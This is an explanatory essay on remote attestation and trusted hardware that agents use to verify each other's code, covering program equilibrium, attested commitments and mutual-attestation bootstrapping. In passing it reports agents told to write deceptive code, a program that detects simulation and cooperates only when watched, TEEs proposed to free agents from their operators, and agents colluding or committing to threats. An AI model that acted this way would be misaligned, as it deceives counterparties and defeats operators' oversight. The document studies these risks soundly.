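# Remote attestation and trusted hardware for verifying another agent's code

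## How one program proves what it is running

In remote attestation, a processor signs a statement identifying the program it has loaded, so that someone elsewhere can check what is running on a machine they cannot inspect. It is mainly used in cloud computing, where customers run software on someone else's hardware and want evidence that the owner has not replaced or altered that software. Autonomous agents, which are programs that negotiate, buy, sell or call services on someone's behalf, can also use it to check what code another agent is running.

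An agent can send a copy of its source code, but this does not prove that it is running that code. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) lists three ways to cheat when there is no attestation: running the program without the promised protection, changing it before loading it, or running a different program that impersonates it. All three look like an honest deployment from outside. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example involving guardrails, which are filters that check an AI agent's answers and actions for safety. Developers advertise that their agents have a guardrail, but users of a remote agent cannot tell whether it runs at all.

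Attestation uses two standard tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single byte of the file changes the string, and it is infeasible to construct a second file with the same string. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. These tools are not enough if the agent applies them itself, because a dishonest agent could hash the right file and sign the hash while running a different file. Something other than the agent has to do the hashing and signing, and the operator (whoever runs the machine) must be unable to interfere with it.

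A trusted execution environment (TEE) fills that role. This part of a processor isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and can attest to what it loaded. The processor encrypts the program's memory with a key that the operator never holds, though the operator can still switch the machine off.

### Agent A checks agent B

Suppose agent A has a dataset to sell and agent B may want to buy it. B needs a sample before it can name a price, but it might keep the sample without buying the dataset. B's developer has published a program that erases the sample if the talks fail. A has examined that program and found it acceptable, but does not know whether B is running it. B runs on a rented server whose AMD processor supports SEV-SNP, a TEE for a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). The steps below follow the account by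 Asad and colleagues.

The first step comes before B's program has executed a single instruction. A small separate processor on the AMD chip takes in the initial memory of the virtual machine page by page and keeps a running hash. For page i it computes

m(i) = H( m(i−1), H(contents of page i), address, type, permissions )

where H is the hash function SHA-384 and m(i−1) is the result for the page before. The last value is the measurement, the hash of the code and initial data loaded into the TEE. Since every value feeds into the next, one changed byte gives a different measurement, and so does loading the same pages in another order or at other addresses. In a typical Linux set-up the measurement covers the virtual machine's firmware, the kernel and its command line, the small file system that the kernel unpacks at start, and the starting state of the processor. It leaves out files that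 the machine reads from disk later and code that it fetches over the network. B's developer therefore has to put the trading program into the initial image, or make the image check the program before running it.

A now sends B a nonce, an unpredictable random number. Without it, B's operator could replay evidence recorded during an earlier honest run. Inside the TEE, B's program generates a new key pair, hashes the nonce together with the public key, and passes the result to the chip in a 64-byte field that the program can fill with any data. The hash includes the public key so that A can later encrypt the sample to a key whose secret half exists only inside the TEE.

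The chip then signs the measurement, the 64 bytes and some data about its firmware and settings. It does so with its attestation key, the secret key that the chip or its firmware holds for this purpose. On AMD's chips the key comes from secrets that AMD fuses into the silicon at the factory, mixed with the version numbers of the firmware, so each chip has its own key and gets another one after an update. The signed statement, about a kilobyte long, is a quote. (AMD's own term is "attestation report".)

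A has never seen this chip's public key before, so it relies on a certificate from AMD, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip with a given firmware version. An intermediate AMD key signs the chip's certificate, and AMD's root key signs the intermediate key. The chain ends there, which makes AMD the trust root. A must already have its own copy of the root key, because if it fetched the key during the check, an attacker on the network could supply a false root key and a matching false chain. A also checks AMD's list of revoked certificates.

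So far, A has established only that some genuine AMD chip signed something. A must still compare the measurement with a reference value, the measurement A expects, and confirm that the 64 bytes match A's random number and B's public key. A also checks that the firmware is recent enough and that debugging mode is off. A can compute the reference value by compiling B's published source and applying the chip's hashing procedure to the result. This requires a reproducible build, a build process that turns the same source code into the same bytes every time. Even a timestamp inside a compiled file is enough to make the values differ.

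Jin and colleagues tested a procedure of this kind with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, running in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE. They simulated a dishonest developer by changing a line of the guardrail's code (10 trials), a random byte of the quote (100 trials), or the agent's answer after it was produced (100 trials). The checks caught every change. Producing a quote took about a tenth of a second and checking one took five milliseconds, but running inside the TEE slowed the agent's answers by 25 to 38 per cent. The simulated developer had no way to sign false quotes, so these trials are evidence that the checking procedure works, but not that the hardware protects its signing key well.

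### The standard roles

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, has published a common vocabulary for remote attestation in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier appraises the evidence, and the relying party uses the verdict to decide what to do. An endorser, usually a manufacturer, vouches that the attester's hardware measures and signs correctly. A reference value provider supplies the values that the verifier compares with the evidence.

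In the example, B's machine is the attester, AMD is the endorser, and A is the verifier, relying party and reference value provider. The architecture allows one party to hold several roles. It also allows A to use an outside service as the verifier. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, B sends its quote to the service and then shows A the signed verdict. In the background-check model, B gives the quote to A, which forwards it to the service. Either way, A no longer has to understand each vendor's format, but it must trust one more party.

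The same document keeps trust, a choice one makes about another system, apart from trustworthiness, a quality of that system which can inform the choice. Attestation gives A evidence of the second kind. If every check succeeds, the quote justifies this sentence:

> A genuine AMD chip, with firmware at least as new as A requires, loaded exactly the initial image with this measurement into a TEE. After A sent its random number, software in that TEE had the chip sign that number together with this public key.

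The sentence assumes that AMD certified only the keys of genuine chips and kept its root key safe, that the attestation key has not leaked, that the operator has not physically attacked the running machine, and that the hash and signature schemes are sound. The attestation key could leak on one generation of AMD chips, because Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret underlying it using only software.

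A needs more than the quote to justify the trade. It must also be right about what the published program does, and the program must have no flaw that would let someone take it over. An attacker who broke in before the program requested its quote could even make the quote attest to a key the attacker chose. Asad and colleagues write that the measurement is "identity, not behavior", and that a chip will correctly report the hash of an image with a backdoor in it. The quote also covers only the image. In the system of Jin and colleagues, the developer's private agent enters the TEE only after the measurement, so the quote identifies the guardrail but not the agent behind it. They warn against advertising the quote as proof of safety.

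### What different hardware isolates and measures

What "the initial image" includes depends on the chip. Intel's SGX has the narrowest boundary. It protects an enclave, a single program running inside a TEE. Costan and Devadas's *Intel SGX Explained* describes SGX's purpose as keeping that program confidential and intact even if the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines) are both malicious. The measurement covers the enclave's code and data, and each page's position and security settings. A separate enclave that Intel wrote, the quoting enclave, signs the measurement.

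SEV-SNP and Intel's newer TDX protect a confidential virtual machine, which is a virtual machine running inside a TEE. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) judge the two better suited to moving a full agent service into a TEE without redesigning it, in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of confidential computing for AI agents. However, A has to be satisfied with the kernel and everything else in the virtual machine's image as well as the program, because the measurement covers all of it. An SGX measurement identifies only one program.

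TDX differs from SEV-SNP in how it records measurements and in what signs the attestation. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes one register for the measurement taken while the virtual machine is being built and four more that software can extend after launch. A quoting enclave produces the signature, so TDX relies on SGX for attestation. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) traces the chain of trust from that enclave through a second Intel enclave to Intel's certificates.

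Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which lie outside all of these boundaries. NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its GPUs with the H100 generation. Because NVIDIA has published few details, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, had to reconstruct much of how the mode works by intercepting the traffic between its parts. The mode needs a confidential virtual machine on the processor that controls the GPU. The GPU produces its own quote, with 64 records that hold hashes of components such as firmware and configuration. The GPU's attestation key derives from a secret in its fuses, and a chain of five certificates links the key to NVIDIA's root. The checking party compares the records with signed files of reference values, which NVIDIA also supplies.

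A GPU's quote establishes that the GPU is genuine and in an approved state, but the software in the virtual machine determines which model it runs. A party that wants to verify an AI agent on such hardware therefore needs quotes for both the GPU and the virtual machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a more recent generation that uses a TDX quote for the virtual machine and an NVIDIA quote for the GPU, with encrypted links between processor and GPU and among the GPUs. Verification then depends on two roots of trust, Intel and NVIDIA.

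### An idealised version

Cryptographers who prove things about attestation use a simpler model than any of these chips. Pass, Shi and Tramèr's *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* defines an ideal processor with two operations. A machine can install a program, and it can resume that program with an input any number of times. The program keeps a private memory between runs. Each run returns an output and a signature over the program and that output. All signatures use a single key that represents the manufacturer, and anyone can obtain its public half.

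A quote from a real chip provides less than this. The chip signs only the measurement and whatever the program puts into the free field, so a program must put a hash of its outputs there to have them attested, as Jin and colleagues do with each question and answer. Even the ideal processor has limits. Pass and colleagues prove that if only one of two parties has one, the two cannot, without further set-up, jointly compute on private inputs in a way that stays secure alongside any other protocols. The obstacle is that the party without a processor can show the signature to outsiders as proof that the other took part. When both have processors, and signatures do not reveal which chip made them, either could have produced the signature, so it no longer proves that the other took part.

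Pass and colleagues do not claim that any existing chip meets their definition. In *AGATE*, Martinico and Kohlweiss doubt that any does, given the number of published attacks. They propose that designers state for each TEE which features it offers, which attacks it permits and what its signatures cover. The software around the chip also needs proofs. Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues (2026) have built the first logic for proving properties of systems that mix trusted, untrusted and attested code. In these systems, a successful attestation changes what one part may assume about another.

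People who agree on how attestation works still disagree about what agents should do with it. Some want agents to use it to make binding commitments. They see it as a practical way to reach what game theorists call program equilibrium, a stable outcome among players who submit programs that can read one another's code. Others want to use TEEs to free agents from their operators, so that nobody can seize an agent's keys or secretly rewrite it. Critics of both uses worry that agents that can verify one another will also find it easier to collude. Others object to the trust root, because they think a chip maker is the wrong party for everyone else to depend on. Some also doubt that a measurement is worth much, because someone can know which code is running and still not know what it will do.

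## The case for attested code as a binding commitment

Two agents that meet once, and whose owners do not trust each other, can miss a deal that would benefit both because neither can make a promise that the other has reason to believe. People back up promises with courts, reputations and the prospect of future business. These work less well for software, since an owner who has cheated can start a new agent under a new name. Some researchers in game theory and cryptography propose putting the promise into the agent's code instead. The agent shows the other agent the program that will decide its next move, along with a quote as evidence that a TEE loaded that program. An owner who can no longer change the program cannot break the promise.

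### The Prisoner's Dilemma, played by programs

The standard model of such a missed deal is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In the dataset sale of the previous section, A cooperates by sending an honest sample, and B cooperates by erasing it if the talks fail. Either can defect, A by sending a worthless sample and B by keeping a good one. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
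|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The usual payoffs are 5 for defecting against a cooperator (T, the temptation to defect), 3 each for mutual cooperation (R, the reward), 1 each for mutual defection (P, the punishment), and 0 for cooperating with a defector (S, the "sucker's payoff"). A gets 5 rather than 3 by defecting if B cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if B defects, so A does better by defecting whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1, although both could have had 3. A promise made beforehand does not help, because it does not change the payoffs.

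Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, has players choose programs instead of moves. Each program receives the other's text as input and outputs its player's move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can raise its expected payoff by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same. The idea predates this paper. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in a paper also titled *Program equilibrium*, credit a 1988 paper by Howard with introducing it. Caspar Oesterheld, who wrote several of the later papers, dates it to about 1984 in an interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), and thinks that people have reinvented it about three times.

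Tennenholtz's example is a program with one rule:

> If the other program's text is the same as mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

This sustains cooperation because neither player gains by switching to another program. If both players submit the program, the texts match, both cooperate, and each gets 3. If B submits anything else, the texts differ, so A's program defects and B gets at most 1. The same holds for A. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation an equilibrium without ruling out mutual defection.

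*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) extended the idea from programs to any "commitment device" that fixes a player's move in response to the other side's device. In the paper's divorce example, the devices are lawyers. Each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses do so, the lawyers cooperate, and neither spouse gains by switching. A device must respond to the other device, not to the move it produces, because commitments that respond to moves can contradict each other. For example, if two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices makes both advertisements true.

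Kalai and colleagues prove that in any two-player game, suitable devices can sustain every achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the other tried to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1. Tennenholtz had proved a similar theorem for programs, but his programs cannot coordinate their random choices. This matters when two rivals each want the other to give way. Suppose that if only one gives way, it gets nothing and the other gets 10. If neither gives way, both get 2, and if both do, both get nothing. A shared coin toss to decide who gives way gives each player 5 on average, while two separate tosses give each only 3.

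### Ways to respond to another program's code

One extra space breaks an exact match, and so does rewording the rule as "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate", which means the same thing. Two developers who have never spoken are unlikely to produce identical files, so researchers later looked for programs that respond to what the other program does.

One approach uses proofs. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study a program that defects unless it finds a proof, at most k characters long, that the other program will cooperate with it. They call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and others call it DupocBot. If the proof system is sound, DUPOC cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it, so nobody can exploit it, and a player who switches from DUPOC to another program can never get the payoff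 of 5.

Two copies of DupocBot can cooperate, even though each seems to wait for a proof about the other. Let C be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". Anyone who reads the code can prove that if C has a short enough proof, the search will find it and the program will cooperate, so C will be true. Löb's theorem states that whenever one can prove "if C is provable, then C is true", one can also prove C. A proof of C therefore exists, and if k is large enough, both copies find it and cooperate. The original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but Critch proved a version with a limit in 2019. The two programs do not need the same limit. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since checked results of this kind in the proof assistant Lean, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026).

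Small changes to the rule can have odd effects. Critch and colleagues also consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. If its proofs are limited to ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of defection is that short. With a large limit, two copies of this seemingly generous program defect against each other, because the argument from Löb's theorem works just as well with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

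A program can simulate the other program instead of proving things about it. If two programs each ran the other and copied its move, however, they would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two copies meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so with ε at 5 per cent the chain is 20 runs long on average. The last run cooperates, and every level above copies it. Against this program, one that always defects gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise. With ε at 5 per cent, that averages 1.2, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. With these payoffs, defecting only some of the time also does no better than always cooperating, as long as ε is at most one third and the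 simulated and real runs use independent random numbers.

Simulation becomes harder with more players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that with three players, each simulation starts almost two new ones on average, so the process never ends. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives a construction that does stop. TEEs add another problem, because a simulated copy of a program cannot get a genuine quote from the chip. A dishonest program could request a quote to detect whether it is being simulated, and cooperate only if it is. The counterpart would have to reject programs whose decision depends on such a request.

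Developers don't all have to choose the same method. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) proved that his simulating program and a proof-based one cooperate with each other, and that this pair is also an equilibrium.

Most real programs are too complicated for these proofs, and no general method can establish what an arbitrary program will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore has a language model read the other agent's code and write a response to it. The agents' strategies have to be ordinary source code, because another agent can't read a neural network's parameters.

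*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well models read strategic code. The models had to predict whether each of 239 programs written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten straight rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a random string. Much stronger models have appeared since.

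They then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other, and rewrite them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous code. They told some agents to avoid deception, some to deceive where it helped, and some only to maximise their payoff. The deceptive agents wrote code meant to mislead its readers, but did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable. In a harder game about collecting coins on a grid, the pure payoff maximisers displaced both types. The programs examined each other's code most in the first round, and later relied more on how the opponent had behaved. This suggests that readable code is most useful to strangers, who have no shared history.

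### What attestation adds

In Tennenholtz's model, both programs run on one shared computer, so the text each program reads is certain to be the text that runs. If the agents were on separate machines, B could send A the text of the matching program, run one that always defects, and collect 5. Attestation lets A detect this by checking the text B sent against the measurement in B's quote.

Exact matching is the closest of the methods above to what a quote provides, because a measurement is a hash and can only be checked for equality. (The next section covers the circularity that arises if each program has to contain the other's hash.) To use proofs, simulation or a language model, A also needs B's source code and a reproducible build that links it to the measurement. A confidential virtual machine makes this harder because its measurement also covers a kernel, and nobody is likely to prove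 much about the kernel.

The commitment also requires the code to stay the same from the moment the TEE loads it until B moves, and a quote alone does not establish this. If B's owner can update the program in the meantime, B is not committed to anything.

The move must also come from the attested program. B's program can sign its move with the key bound to its quote, and whoever carries out the moves can reject any without that signature. If the move is a payment, the TEE should hold the only key to the money, because an owner with another key could let the program cooperate and then defect through another channel. The operator can still switch the machine off, perhaps just after A's half of the exchange has arrived, so the two moves should take effect together or not at all, for example through an escrow that releases the goods and the payment at the same time.

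### How much doubt the bargain bears

None of this has to work perfectly. Let p be the chance that a counterpart with a valid quote will in fact defect, for whatever reason. If A goes ahead with the bargain, it gets R with probability 1 − p and S with probability p. If A refuses to commit itself, it gets P, because an honest counterpart's program defects when it sees that A has not committed. Going ahead is at least as good as refusing when

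(1 − p)R + pS ≥ P, which is the same as p ≤ (R − P) / (R − S).

With the payoffs above, the limit is 2/3. A can go ahead even if it thinks B is more likely to cheat than not, because being cheated leaves it only 1 worse off than having no deal. This is the best argument for attested commitments between agents that make many small trades. The argument weakens quickly as the possible loss grows. If S is −10, the limit falls to about 15 per cent, and if S is −100, it falls to about 2 per cent.

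The risk p includes both forged quotes and the chance that A has misunderstood the program. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test, o4-mini's overall error rate was about 12 per cent. An agent that misjudged that share of the programs it approved could accept the bargain at S = 0 but not at S = −100, even with perfect hardware.

The value of p also depends on the stakes. A counterpart that can cheat gains T − R on every deal, so a method of forging quotes with a fixed cost pays for itself once the deals are large or numerous enough. The risk of cheating therefore tends to rise as the risk that A can tolerate falls.

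### Commitments about secrets

The Prisoner's Dilemma assumes that both sides know the payoffs, but many deals fail because one side knows something it is afraid to reveal. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries in a dispute over territory. One country's army may be strong or weak. If the army is strong, the country could avoid a war by letting inspectors see this, but the inspectors would also learn where its defences are vulnerable. It refuses the inspection, the other country offers too little, and they fight.

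DiGiovanni and Clifton extend the commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues to cover the disclosure of private information. Each device determines both how its owner acts and whether its owner's private information is revealed, depending on the other side's device. The strong country can then open its army to inspection only if the other side's device rules out using the findings for an attack. They prove that such devices can sustain every efficient outcome that leaves each player at least as well off as it would be if the others punished it. In 2023 they described these abilities as "inaccessible to current systems".

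Attestation now supplies part of what they need, since it can show how a program will treat the information it receives, but it does not show that the information is true. The theorem assumes that nobody with a weak army can pretend to reveal a strong one, and attestation would not detect a false figure given to a program in a TEE. Someone else, such as an inspector, would have to vouch for the input.

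This is less of a problem when the secret itself is for sale, because the buyer's agent can examine it. Information is notoriously hard to sell because buyers will not pay for an idea they have not seen, and have no need to pay once they have seen it. Patents and non-disclosure agreements help only after a breach, and only if the seller can prove it. In *NDAI*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose that both sides send agents to negotiate inside a TEE.

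In the model, the seller has information worth ω, a number between 0 and 1 that only the seller knows. Without a buyer, the seller can get a fraction α of that value. With no protection, the buyer would keep whatever it saw and pay nothing, so the seller reveals nothing and gets αω. In the TEE, the seller's agent shows the information to the buyer's agent, which has a fixed budget, and the two bargain over a price. The TEE releases the information to the buyer and the payment to the seller if both accept, and deletes everything if either declines.

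Bargaining gives the seller what it could have had alone, a share α of the information's value ω, plus half of the gain from trade. Its total share is θ = (1 + α)/2. If ω is 0.5 and α is 0.4, the seller would get 0.2 alone. In the TEE it sells the information for 0.35, and the buyer keeps the other 0.15. The main theorem is that if the agents serve their owners faithfully and ω is at most a security limit Φ, the only equilibrium is full disclosure at the price θω, and both sides are better off than without the TEE. If ω exceeds Φ, the seller reveals only a part worth Φ.

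Φ depends on how well the hardware deters theft. Stephenson and colleagues split the secret among TEEs from different providers, so that k providers would have to collude to steal it. If each provider's breach comes to light with probability d, and each culprit then pays a penalty C, theft does not pay as long as ω is at most

Φ = k · C · (1 − (1 − d)^k) / (1 − d)^k.

If d is 10 per cent, a single TEE can protect a secret worth one ninth of the penalty, while a scheme that three providers must collude to break can protect one worth 1.1 times the penalty. The formula assumes that the chances of detection are independent, which a flaw shared by all the TEEs would undermine. It also assumes that someone can identify the culprits and make them pay, which would be in doubt if the thief were anonymous.

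The agents may also make mistakes. Stephenson and colleagues show that a budget cap limits how much a careless buyer's agent can overpay, while the seller's agent can reject offers that are too low. In their example with θ = 0.6, the buyer's expected gain disappears when errors reach 0.4 without the cap and 0.6 with it.

They prefer this arrangement to zero-knowledge proofs, which let a seller prove chosen facts about a secret without revealing it, because the buyer may not know which facts to ask for. For example, a buyer who learns only that something can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline may expect a forklift when the seller has an elephant. *Conditional Recall* (2025) treats the deletion as a commitment in its own right. An agent in a TEE can show that it runs a program that deletes information, whereas people cannot prove that they have forgotten something.

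Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, argue more broadly for commitments that do not depend on a trusted intermediary. Much research on cooperation between AI systems assumes that agents can see one another's true parameters, or that a neutral mediator vouches for them. Sun and colleagues point out that an agent could bribe the mediator to misreport its parameters, and that no single victim could prove it. They recommend devices built from cryptography and blockchains, which already handle large sums of money while under attack. In practice, commitments on a blockchain can still go wrong, because whoever orders the transactions can see other people's commitments first and profit by inserting their own just before or after them.

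### Threats

A device that makes promises credible can also make threats credible. Threats are often weak because carrying them out hurts the person who made them, so a target can refuse and expect that person to back down. An attested program removes this weakness because it has to carry out the threat even when doing so hurts the person who made it.

The theorems about commitment allow many unequal deals. In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld describes an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time, because the second player's program defects completely if it does not get these terms. With the payoffs used here, the favoured player averages 3.8 and the other 1.8. A player that can commit first can demand full cooperation while cooperating only slightly more than a third of the time itself, which gives it about 4.3 and leaves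 the other barely better off than with mutual defection. Sun and colleagues report that learning agents have ended up with contracts of this kind, in which one side took almost the whole gain. They expect real agents to compete to commit first, even by attacking the network to block other agents' commitments.

Kalai and colleagues make commitment voluntary by letting every player play the original game without a device. This gives players limited protection, because the other side's device can punish anyone who doesn't use one. In their divorce example, the flexible lawyer is aggressive towards a spouse who has not hired a lawyer.

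A better defence is for the target to commit as well. An agent can run an attested program that rejects every offer below an even split, so that anyone who reads it can see that threats will not work. But two programs may define an even split differently, in which case both defect and neither owner can intervene.

Stephenson and colleagues consider a mild version of the problem in their own scheme, in which a buyer gives its agent a small budget to force the price down. They answer that the buyer would lose the most valuable deals, and that the seller could respond by revealing only as much as the budget pays for. They also suggest that the two sides inspect the budget before they start. These replies work because the seller can walk away with its secret intact, so they do not help the target of a program that will do harm unless it is paid.

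*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies commitments that leave no party worse off than it would have been without them. A developer could limit an agent to such commitments, and a counterpart could verify the limit from the attested code. That would reassure people who deal with the agent, but it would not restrain an extortionist, who has no reason to accept the limit.

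## How two programs can each check the other

In a bargain between two attested programs, such as the dataset sale, each has to check the other. For A to check B, A's developer can build B's published program, compute its measurement and write the result into A's code as the reference value. But if B's developer then does the same with A, B's code changes, and its measurement no longer matches the value in A.

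Suppose measurements are only four characters long. B's developer leaves a blank where A's measurement belongs, and this version of B has the measurement 7f3a. A's developer writes 7f3a into A, which gives A the measurement c21e. B's developer then fills the blank with c21e. That changes B's code, so B's measurement becomes 90bd and the value in A is wrong. Correcting A changes A's measurement, which makes the value in B wrong, and the cycle never ends. A pair of values that are both correct may exist, but with the 384-bit hash that AMD uses, finding it by trial would take around 2^384 attempts.

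*Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) calls this the reference-value bootstrapping problem. Each program could avoid it by reading the other's measurement from a file at start-up, but the operator controls that file. B's operator could enter the measurement of a program of its own, and B would then trust that program without any change in B's quote.

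### Five existing solutions

Imamura lists five existing ways to solve or avoid the problem. The most direct is to let a third party decide which measurements are acceptable. AWS's *Verify enclave counterparties with reproducible builds and cryptographic attestation* describes a notary service for programs that jointly sign payments from separate enclaves. The notary adds a measurement to its list once enough members of a fixed group have signed it, and the enclaves fetch the list when they start. Apache Teaclave's *Mutual Attestation* describes a method that needs no online service, in which enclaves contain the public keys of outside auditors and load measurements that those auditors have signed. The auditors' keys stay the same when a program changes, so neither program's measurement depends on the other's. However, the notary's signers and the auditors can approve any program, including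 a malicious one.

Another approach is to let the operators supply the list and have the programs check that they all hold the same one. In *Secure Distributed Applications the DECENT Way* (Zheng and Arden, 2020), each program loads a list of acceptable measurements after the chip has measured the program. A certificate ties the list to the program, and two programs communicate only if their lists are identical. This requirement also prevents an attack involving three programs. If A's code contains B's measurement but B loads C's measurement at start-up, B's operator can name a malicious C, and B will pass A's data to it. When the lists must be identical, A would detect that B's list differs from its own. But a program cannot determine from a list of hashes what code they represent, so somebody outside has to draw up the right list.

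Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP both have a field that the operator fills in at launch and cannot change afterwards. The field is included in the quote but is not part of the measurement. Momose, Qin and colleagues used a similar field in SGX in 2025. In the dataset sale, A's code would contain B's measurement, and B's operator would enter A's measurement in the field when launching B. A would then check the field in B's quote and not go ahead with the sale if it held anything other than A's measurement.

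Chen and Zhang (2020), in *MAGE*, exploit the way SGX computes a measurement. The chip hashes an enclave's pages one after another, so anyone who knows the intermediate state of the hash and the remaining pages can finish the calculation. Let s(A) be the state after A's own pages and s(B) the state after B's. Both programs then load the same final segment D, which contains s(A) and s(B):

measurement of A = the hash continued from s(A) over D

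measurement of B = the hash continued from s(B) over D

D depends on the intermediate states but not on the final measurements, so the developers can compute it without a circular dependency. Each program can then derive the other's measurement from its own memory. Supporting up to 85 enclaves used 62 KB of memory in each, and deriving one measurement took about 22 microseconds. The developers never have to show each other their code, but every type of TEE needs its own version of the method, with modified tools that load the shared segment in the right place.

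The last of the five avoids the problem by using only one program. Every party runs the same image, which contains the code for all roles, and a setting makes one copy the seller and another the buyer. Each copy requests a quote about itself, reads its own measurement from the quote and uses it as the reference value for every other party. Beekman, Manferdelli and Wagner described this approach in 2016. It puts into practice Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Here the program gets its own hash from the chip and compares hashes instead of texts.

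The common image is as fragile as the program in the theory, but it can do more because its copies can play different roles. A matching measurement does not show which role a copy is playing, so, as Imamura points out, the other side must also know from the source code that the program fixes its role, acts on it and reports it truthfully. Every copy must also carry code it never uses, and changing any role requires a new image for everyone.

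### Programs that can rebuild each other

In Imamura's own solution, the two programs remain different, and each contains enough information to reconstruct the other's source code. When a program runs, it computes the other's measurement from that source. This requires neither a third party nor a special chip feature.

To see why this is possible, write φ_e(x) for the output of the program with source text e on input x. Let f(a, b, x) describe what A should do on input x if it had the source texts a and b of both programs, and let g(a, b, x) describe the same for B. The task is to find two texts a and b such that, for every x,

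φ_a(x) = f(a, b, x)

φ_b(x) = g(a, b, x).

These are fixed-point equations, in which the unknowns appear on both sides. Another example is x = cos x, which looks circular but has a solution near 0.739.

For a single program, the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a solution always exists. His second recursion theorem states that for every computable function f(e, x) there is a program text e with

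φ_e(x) = f(e, x).

In other words, any program that needs its own source code as an extra input can be rewritten to work without that input. The proof uses an operation s(p, y), which takes the text p of a program with two inputs and fixes the first input at y. Let j be the text of a program that, given y and x, computes f(s(y, y), x). Now choose e = s(j, j), which is the program j with its own text as its first input. Then

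φ_e(x) = φ_j(j, x) = f(s(j, j), x) = f(e, x).

The simultaneous form of the theorem, which Imamura takes from a 1993 book by Raymond Smullyan, covers any number of programs. It treats k programs as one large program with an extra input i that selects a member. Kleene's theorem gives the large program access to its own text e, and fixing the extra input at i gives the text of each member, e_i = s(e, i). The result is a set of texts with

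φ_{e_i}(x) = f_i(e_1, …, e_k, x) for every i from 1 to k.

The proof is also a recipe, and Imamura turned it into a tool for Python programs called PyReflect. Its output for two programs has this structure:

> A = header + "I am A" + data + helper code + A's instructions
>
> B = header + "I am B" + data + helper code + B's instructions

Both files hold the same data, which contain the header, the helper code and both sets of instructions, but no hash and no copy of the data themselves. To reconstruct B, A's helper code writes out the header, the line "I am B", the data that A already holds, the helper code and B's instructions. The result matches B's file byte for byte, so A can hash it. A quine, a program that prints its own source code, uses the same trick. The files stay small. In one test, a pair of programs totalling 0.9 KB grew to 3.4 KB each.

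Each program holds the other's source code, not just its hash, so A can check that B's program verifies A. An auditor who has one program can likewise inspect the whole group. However, every developer must reveal source code to all the others, which Chen and Zhang's method does not require.

The method also requires a measurement that can be computed from the source and comes out the same every time. This is easy for a Python script if the machine measures the script file itself. But most TEEs measure a compiled image, so A has to compile B's source and get exactly the image that B's operator loaded. This requires a reproducible build, which can be prevented by dependencies without fixed versions or by changes in the order in which the linker joins files. Trail of Bits' *Enhancing trust for SGX enclaves* (2024) describes one remedy, a version of Intel's SGX toolkit for the Nix build system,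 with which anyone can rebuild the same enclave.

### Two prototypes

Imamura built a prototype for each case. In the first, two Python scripts exchange keys, and each then reconstructs and hashes the other's source. Each script also requests a quote from the other's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that stores hashes in registers and signs them. The scripts exchange encrypted messages only if both quotes match.

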